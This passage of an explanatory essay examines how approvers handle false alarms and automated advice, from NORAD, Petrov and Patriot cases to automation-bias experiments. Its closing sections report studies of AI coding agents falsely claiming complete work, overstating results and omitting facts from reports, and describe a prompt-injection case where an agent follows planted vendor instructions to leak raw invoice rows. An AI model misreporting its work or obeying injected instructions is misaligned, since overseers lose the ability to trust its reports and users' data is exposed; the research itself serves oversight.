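Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken part in the operation. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike that killed* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or notice mainly what supports an existing belief. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he found no violation of the law of war and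 no criminal negligence by any individual, and that he described a process breakdown involving many people.

Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. Said told reporters, "They 100% did not pick up on the child", CBS News reports. The investigators found the child only when they reviewed the footage afterwards.

Said added that he had weeks to study data that the strike team had to judge in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. This is a fair warning against judging the team in hindsight, especially about a small figure on a video. But the team had far longer than the crew of the *Vincennes*, and the longer observers watch a harmless man, the more likely they are to see him do something that looks suspicious. If the chance of this is 10% each hour, the chance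 that it happens at least once in eight hours is 57%. Observers who record that hour and forget the other seven will mistake it for confirmation.

Said came from outside the strike planners' chain of command, so his review was more independent than Fogarty's. But the Pentagon classified his full report, and outsiders cannot check which assumptions the team made or what evidence it had for each.

### Warnings that officers rightly disbelieved

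On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian organisation that warns of missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. Land-based missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. Radar sites detected no attack, and after six minutes satellites had not confirmed one either, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

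*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes more false alarms that NORAD had the following June. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from land. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's command post received its own indication of submarine-launched missiles.

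Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Engineers traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. The messages normally reported zero missiles, and the chip was randomly replacing some zeros with twos. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* puts the chip's price at 46 cents. The error returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

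On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, and ground radars showed no missiles, according to Russia Matters. He also distrusted the satellite system, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure it was false, according to an account on RallyPoint.

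Petrov's job was to report warnings to his superiors, and he could not have launched missiles himself. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) disputes the popular claim that he saved the world, because Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate rather than to launch as soon as they detected one. Petrov may still have prevented a dangerous alert, but other people and procedures stood between his report and a war.

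### Why these warnings failed to persuade

A low starting estimate explains much of what happened at NORAD. Hart and Goldwater report that in the 18 months to June 1980, officers met 147 times to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and none was an attack. By a standard statistical estimate, that record suggests fewer than about 2% of such detections would be real in similar conditions. An officer with that experience has good reason to doubt the next detection. A low starting estimate explains less about Petrov, because the Soviet Air Force had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier and relations with the United States were tense.

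Independent data can help an approver check a report, but only once it is available and if someone consults it directly. Petrov's radars could not have detected missiles until minutes after launch, so at first the lack of a detection was almost no evidence either way. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's messages with data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD had no display of what it was transmitting, so its own screens could look normal while it sent out warnings of an attack. On the *Vincennes* the correct altitude was on several screens, but the captain heard a false one from people he trusted.

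Extra time helped when officers used it to check another source. The Kabul team had hours, while the American nuclear commanders had minutes. Part of the commanders' advantage was that they could protect their aircraft while they checked, without attacking anyone.

Luck also played a part. The faulty chip sent different nonsense to each command post. If it had sent them all data showing the same believable attack, the officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt. Petrov's belief that an attack would be massive was itself a story he fitted the evidence to. He reached the right answer because the false alarm happened to be small. The same reasoning would have misled him if the satellites had falsely reported hundreds of missiles, or if the United States had begun a real attack with five.

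Nobody was attacking in any of these five cases, so an officer who disbelieved every warning would have been right each time. But the Navy had also faced a real attack in May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate *Stark* by mistake. Afterwards the Navy stressed to its commanders that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who recognised the false data in 1980 would also have recognised a real attack that followed it. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of a disturbing "complacency" about false alerts.

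Judging a decision by its result can mislead even a careful reviewer. Suppose 100 officers each face an alarm with a 1% chance of being real, and each decides not to retaliate. On average, one of them is facing a real attack. A reviewer who looks only at results will blame that officer and praise the other 99 for the same decision. A fairer reviewer would start with the estimate each officer wrote down at the time, before learning what happened. The reviewer would also include ordinary, forgotten alarms, because a famous disaster or rescue is a poor guide to how often a rule works.

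### Deciding in advance what would stop the action

An approver can protect herself from her first impression by writing down, before the pressure begins, what evidence would make her stop. Once she is under pressure, she can easily find a reason to dismiss each contrary fact. The evidence should be something specific that a named person can look for.

| Action | Evidence that stops it | Who looks for it and can halt the action | Latest time to halt |
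|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at an approaching aircraft | Its altitude is rising | An operator who reads the data and had no part in identifying the aircraft | Just before the ship's defences become less effective |
| A drone strike on a car | A child is in view | A video analyst | Just before launch |
| A $400,000 payment to a new account | The supplier, reached on the number in the contract, did not change its account | Any clerk handling the payment | Just before the bank sends the money |

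The first row needs the most care. Crowe pointed out that an aircraft high in the air can still attack, so a rising altitude doesn't prove that an aircraft is harmless. But a reading that showed the aircraft climbing would have contradicted the report of a descent and given Rogers a reason to ask for a second reading. Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports that change the assessment of the situation just as the captain is about to fire.

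The person looking for this evidence also needs the power to pause the action. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" could only offer an opinion, which the captain could acknowledge and then carry on. If the officer had been able to impose a ten-second pause, someone would have had time to read the altitude. The pause should be short and for a specific check, because a longer veto would let one nervous person stop every legitimate action. The person who can impose it should not be the one who produced the original report. Hart and Goldwater similarly recommended that the officers who decide whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who respond to it.

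The approver then has to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *r* the chance that a check would expose a false report, *L* the loss from acting on a false report, and *D* the extra loss that the delay would cause if the threat is real. Waiting for the check is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* > *p* × *D*.

Suppose a ship's officers are 90% sure that an approaching aircraft is hostile. If they fire and are wrong, they will kill 290 people. A ten-second look at the altitude has an 80% chance of exposing the mistake, so it saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 290, or about 23 lives on average. Suppose also that if the aircraft is hostile, the delay adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing the ship and its crew of 300. The delay then loses 0.9 × 0.02 × 300, or about 5 lives on average. The officers should look, even though they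 are probably right. This calculation counts all lives equally, but a captain may believe that his duty to his crew requires him to give their lives more weight.

### When waiting is the worse choice

With the same figures, the officers should fire without looking if they are more than about 97.5% sure. If they are 90% sure, they should still fire without looking if the delay would add more than about 9 percentage points to the chance of losing the ship. Rogers also had limited time to check, because his defensive missiles became less effective inside 10 miles and the aircraft was covering more than 6 miles a minute. He had already held his fire at 20 miles, and by 06:54 he had time for a quick reading of the altitude but not for a long discussion.

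Waiting is also worse when no useful evidence can arrive in time (*r* is zero), because the delay then has drawbacks and no benefit. An approver who wants to wait should therefore be able to say what evidence she expects and when. If she can't, she should decide on the evidence she has. If she does wait, she should settle in advance what happens if the deadline passes without an answer, because otherwise the outcome will be whatever happens by default.

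A mild precaution may be right even when the threat is probably false. A 1% chance of a missile attack is far too low to justify retaliation, but it may justify starting the bombers' engines, since the crews can switch them off again. Hart and Goldwater defended Strategic Air Command's decision to send the crews to their aircraft on these grounds. They also report that, under most conditions, the command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

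Even a reversible step can be hard to stop once it has begun. An order to cancel has to reach everyone who was told to prepare. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the alert procedure was still running, even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

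## Allowing for trust in automated advice

When NORAD's messages showed missiles in June 1980, officers checked them against sensor data. People check less often when they work with a machine that is nearly always right, which exposes them to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem the machine did not flag. A payments clerk makes a commission error if she blocks a genuine supplier because the fraud software flagged the account as suspicious, even though the contract in her files shows that the account is right. She makes an omission error if she releases a fraudulent payment because no warning appeared.

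Automation bias can cause both errors. It overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, but either can occur without the other. A clerk who never opens the contracts is complacent, even in a month when the software makes no mistakes. If the clerk opens a contract, sees that it contradicts the software's output and follows the output anyway, the clerk shows automation bias without complacency.

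Relying on a machine can also be reasonable, like the superior's deference to a reliable subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. Suppose the software is wrong about 1 payment in 1,000 and a check takes $2 of the clerk's time. She should then check only when a mistake would cost more than $2,000, which means trusting the software on small payments but not on large ones.

### The founding experiments

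*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six other occasions.

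The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Every fault was therefore visible on the screen, so in this report's terms coverage was 100% and the experiment measured only detection.

| What the aid did | Occasions | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 71.9 (82%) | 83.0 (94%) |
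| Said nothing | 6 | 5.8 (97%) | 3.6 (59%) |
| Gave a wrong direction | 6 | about 6 (100%) | 2.1 (35%) |
| All occasions | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Skitka does not state the unaided score for the six occasions with wrong directions, but subtracting the other scores from the total gives it.

The aid helped overall, although it made the students much worse at noticing the faults it missed or created. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was silent or wrong. If each lost response had done more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without it.

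The students who had the aid would also have done better without it if its advice had been faulty more than about 20% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way. Wickens and Dixon (2007), who combined the results of 20 studies of imperfect aids, put the limit nearer 30%. The 20% figure may be too low for Skitka's aid, because the unaided students did far better on the 12 occasions when the aid was faulty than on the other 88, which suggests that those 12 events happened to be easier to see.

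The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong directions. An approver who says she doesn't fully trust a program may likewise do what it recommends. Students who thought the aid was often wrong made fewer errors, but they may have learned how often it was wrong by checking it.

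Airline pilots made the same errors. In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed 55% of the failures that the automation did not announce. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the pilots said in interviews that such a message alone would not justify doing so.

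Pilots also tended to remember other signs of trouble that had never appeared. An approver may likewise sincerely overstate what she checked when an investigator asks, so a log of the records she opened would be better evidence.

### How attention produces the errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias through people's limited attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people take it away from the one that a machine seems to handle well. Complacency therefore appears mainly when people have other things to do, such as the joystick task Skitka's students had.

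Their account includes a feedback loop in which a person checks the gauges less often, nothing goes wrong, and so she checks them even less. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. When the machine visibly fails, trust drops quickly and recovers slowly. A more reliable machine fails less often, so its users get fewer reminders to check the gauges.

Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who check the right instrument and still follow wrong advice, because they do not take in what the instrument shows or they discount it. These commission errors can therefore still occur under a rule that requires everyone to open the source record.

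The same account explains why experience and training help only partly. An expert can recognize a wrong answer better than a novice can, but only if she is paying attention to it. Ordinary practice with a good machine also gives her more experience of trusting it successfully. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that neither simple practice nor instructions prevent them.

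Moray and Inagaki (2000) raised a good objection to much of this research. Missing a rare failure does not prove that someone monitored too little. If it is sensible to check one item in ten, a person who does so will miss about nine in ten failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to compare how often people check with how often they should, but many experiments recorded only the misses.

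In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer and showed them a suggested grade for each, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all ten practice images, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
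|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half the images wrong. Only five readers were very experienced, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. The direction of the result is convincing, but the drop in accuracy may be a different size in a hospital.

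### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar. It has semi-automatic and automatic modes. John Hawley, an Army psychologist writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), counts it among the first American weapons able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

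The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the object's identification transponder, received no answer and launched, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

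The crew had few other ways to check the symbol:

- The transponder could answer in an encrypted mode or in a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode into the battery's equipment.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.
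- They could have waited. The inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew's transponder query was hardly an independent test of the computer's classification, because Patriot already counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The inquiry thought the transponder had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit. If the whole unit had failed, having the missing codes might not have saved the aircraft, although the inquiry judged that their absence made the accident more likely.

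The computer's criteria were also too broad. The programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met the criteria. The crew's training stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system rather than recognising false alarms.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators traced the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes.

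On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. According to a press report of Central Command's findings, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence coordination centre, which labelled the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery detected the jet and made the same mistake. The three units that appeared to agree were not independent sources, because the centre got its information from the first battery and the second battery used the same type of radar and software.

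Investigators and researchers have disagreed about what to fix. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and, SpaceNews reports, blamed too much autonomy, poor identification systems and a failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Hawley put more weight on training. In his paper, quoted in Breaking Defense (2017), he called an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* criticises designers who automate everything they can and leave people to override the rest, a job operators find hard to do well.

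*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot malfunction to an earlier cause, a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. It argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction.

The Tornado case supports several of these explanations, but it is a weaker example of automation bias than its fame suggests. Automation bias requires that the person had better evidence available, and this crew had almost none. A sceptical crew with the same screen, no working communications and one minute to decide might also have fired. Wider training would have helped the crew doubt the symbol, but without working communications they would still have had little to check it against.

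According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were friendly shootdowns. That matches two in eleven, too few to establish a reliable rate but enough to show that the computer's label needed checking. Ten years later the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still judged that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

Before the Minab strike, the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence risked an omission error, because they could have taken the absence of a flag to mean that the intelligence was current.

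### When people reject good advice

People also reject machines that are better than they are. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's.

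But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible, since most of the participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Experts in the experiments discounted algorithmic advice, which made them less accurate.

Radiologists can discount automated advice too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) studied 180 radiologists and found that AI predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. Dratsch's readers, who saw a definite grade, gave the AI's advice too much weight, so profession alone doesn't determine which mistake people make.

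Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow algorithmic advice selectively, when it matches their prejudices. They ran the experiments in the Netherlands, where the tax authority had used an algorithm in wrongly accusing thousands of families of benefit fraud. In one experiment, participants were more willing to act on an algorithm's low rating of a teacher if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. A later experiment with civil servants did not reproduce the effect, and none of the three experiments found that people deferred to algorithms more than to human advisers.

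Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both too much and too little reliance on AI advice in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more.

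This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some approvers worse by making them less cautious before they know what the system gets wrong. But the participants were members of the public making choices in a survey, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among trained officers. Horowitz and Kahn also didn't randomly assign people to learn about AI, so the people who knew more may have differed in other ways.

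### When following every recommendation is better

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe. A program advises her to approve or refuse each one, and its advice is correct for 90% of the unsafe requests and 90% of the legitimate ones. She overrides 10% of its correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones.

| Policy | Unsafe requests approved, out of 100 | Legitimate requests approved, out of 900 |
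|---|---|---|
| Follow the program every time | 10 | 810 |
| Override in both directions | 15 | 765 |
| Override only to refuse | 6 | 729 |

She is four times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, so her doubts are some evidence that the advice is wrong. But the program is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so 90 of her 130 overrides replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. She approves more unsafe requests and refuses more legitimate ones than the program would, so following it every time is better, whichever error does more harm.

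In general, let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of wrong ones that she overrides and *f* the share of right ones that she overrides. Her overrides raise accuracy only if

*h* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is 9 for a program that is correct 90% of the time and 99 for one that is correct 99% of the time. As the program improves, she needs much better judgement to add anything.

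The approver can still be useful if she is only allowed to change the program's approvals into refusals. This prevents 4 unsafe approvals and causes 81 extra refusals, which is worthwhile if an unsafe approval does more than about 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That may well be true for a wire transfer or an air strike. An organisation could let the approver refuse on her own but require a second opinion before she approves something the program would have refused.

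The example assumes that somebody has measured the program's accuracy on requests like these. Nobody had measured Patriot's accuracy on Tornados descending into Kuwait. A fraudster who learns what the program overlooks can also make its past accuracy irrelevant, and an approver who always follows the program would then approve all his requests.

Experiments show that people often fail to improve on a good machine's results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI working alone. When the person alone was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. An organisation should therefore find out whether the person or the AI is better at a given kind of request before it decides which may overrule the other.

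### Experiments with current AI systems

The aid in Skitka's simulator reported events from a short list, and students could check its reports against a gauge on the same screen. A language model gives advice on almost any question, often with reasons, and its user may have nothing comparable to check the advice against. The user also decides when to consult the model.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. These participants consulted it on more than half the puzzles. In the first of three experiments, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people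 more confident, even after it had misled them.

On those figures, the assistant would raise average accuracy if it were right more than 37.5% of the time. The threshold is low partly because people do badly on trick puzzles without help. Because it is so low, someone who looks only at average performance may not notice that people have stopped checking. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but wrong advice still did harm.

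Doctors showed a similar weakness after training. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. The physicians who received the errors scored about 73%, while the others scored 85%. The course evidently did not protect them fully, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

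Long use of AI may also weaken the skill a person needs to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall.

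In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They review earlier research rather than report a new experiment, and some of that research concerns essay writing and other tasks far from approvals. The most relevant evidence for approvers is that people take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, a problem that does not arise with a warning light.

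None of these experiments used the strongest systems of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes on many tasks. Trusting these systems therefore does less harm, but users also get less practice at catching their mistakes. It is still unclear whether people now catch a larger or smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

### What the remedies achieve

Warning people about automation bias reduced some errors in a second experiment by Skitka, in which 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Students given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directions. Those who learned about the two types of error beforehand followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Telling students only that they must verify every direction did not reliably reduce the number, and neither did adding a second crew member or showing the word "Verify" on the screen.

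None of these measures reduced omission errors. That makes sense for the on-screen prompt, which could appear only when the aid gave a direction. To catch problems that a machine doesn't flag, a person needs a reason to look that doesn't come from the machine, such as a fixed schedule or a random sample of the items it passed.

Deciding before seeing the advice also helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making 199 people think for themselves while choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One required an answer before showing the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it, and participants liked them least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

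However, people who commit to an answer before seeing automated advice may also resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose a program is right 90% of the time, and that having approvers decide before they see its advice lowers their acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 45% and of right advice from 95% to 90%. In 100 requests, they would accept wrong advice 1.5 fewer times and reject right advice 4.5 more times. Deciding first is therefore worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, so it suits rare, serious actions better than routine ones.

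Showing a confidence score with automated advice can help people choose which advice to check. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that these scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy on each case. The scores did not make the final decisions more accurate, apparently because people had little to add on the cases where the AI's confidence was low. A score is more useful if the approver can respond to a low one by consulting an independent source. A score would not have helped the Patriot crew if the computer had given its wrong answer a high one.

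Explanations of AI advice have helped less than their popularity suggests. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure with help from AI models. Some models were deliberately biased, and some came with an image highlighting the part of the X-ray that the prediction was based on.

| Help from the AI | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without help |
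|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. An explanation helps if it points to something the approver can verify, such as a clause in a contract, but a plausible explanation she can't check may only persuade her.

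Accountability reduced errors among students, but the evidence from pilots is less clear. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told students that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, while accountability for other things, such as speed, did not help. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

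Pilots can already lose their licences, and possibly their lives, through their mistakes, so an experimenter could add little to their accountability. The same is probably true of a commander who signs for a strike. To change what such people do, accountability has to apply to a specific step they might otherwise skip, such as naming the record they compared with the machine's advice.

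## Approving an AI agent's action on the agent's own account

An approver can check a machine's advice against a record only if the machine did not also write the record. When an AI agent asks for permission, it has usually done the work so far and written both the request and the description of that work. The FBI agents who applied for the Carter Page wiretaps also described the situation in support of their own request, but they risked prosecution if they lied. An AI agent has no career or licence to lose, and it may have taken dozens of steps since a person last looked.

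### A forbidden result from permitted steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. It follows the instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

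| Step | Why it looks permitted | What the approver would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | The task requires it | |
| Read the vendor's note | The note concerns the invoices | Someone other than the user put instructions in it |
| Write report.csv | The totals have to go in some file | The file holds raw rows |
| Send report.csv to the auditor | The user approved both the tool and the recipient | The auditor would receive data that the user wanted to keep back |

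Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because an approver can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A prompt that gives only the tool, the file name and the recipient leaves out those earlier steps, so even a careful reader would approve the request.

The approver could open report.csv and would soon see the rows. Opening the file would help less if it were a large program or a compressed archive. Asking the agent what the file contains may not help either, since an agent that has followed planted instructions could say that it contains the totals.

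Many people are now asked to approve an AI agent's actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while they worked. A single programming task can produce dozens of approval prompts. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of research and open-source systems, the only alternative commercial agents tend to offer is screening by another AI system, which users can't always control.

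### False claims in agents' reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with logs of the agents' actions. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those. The accuracy figures for their detection software imply that about one claim in five was false or unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, but the agent had no grounds for them.

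In an analysis of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% of the claims overstated what the agent's work had achieved, often alongside work it had really done. One agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change that the user wanted updated stayed as it was. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" after a health check on the old version. An approver who looked for evidence would have found real tests or a real health check, and might have stopped there.

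Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured one kind of false claim directly. They gave 12 AI models up to five review tasks each, such as looking for security flaws in a billing program, and checked which files the agents had opened. Each model could take in all of a task's files at once. The test was lenient because it counted a file as read if the agent had seen just one line unique to it.

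| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32%) |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 (13%) |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (19%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) |

At most 47% of the claims of complete review were true (366 of 775), assuming that every agent that read all the files said so. Agents that made the claim falsely missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that read every file. The five tasks are a narrow sample, and another AI model classified the wording of the reports, but the logs show which files the agents skipped.

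The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 made the false claim in only 8 of 82 incomplete runs and left the gap unmentioned in 54. A check for false statements would therefore catch most of Claude's misleading reports and few of Grok's.

Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, which report tests of new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion. Anthropic acknowledges in one card that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it directs, without verifying them. When that happens, the report has passed through two agents before a person reads it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours in programming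 work.

### What the reports leave out

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured omissions in coding agents' reports. They wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks and gave them to an AI model that could read either the agent's reports or the full record.

| Source of the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
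| Everything shown on the agent's terminal screen | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, asked directly | 93.6% |

In one task, an agent discovered that some websites might crash when a user changed a password and then returned on another device, but its reports did not convey this. Even at the end of the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, a reader of the reports could answer 57% of the questions, compared with 92% for a reader of the full record.

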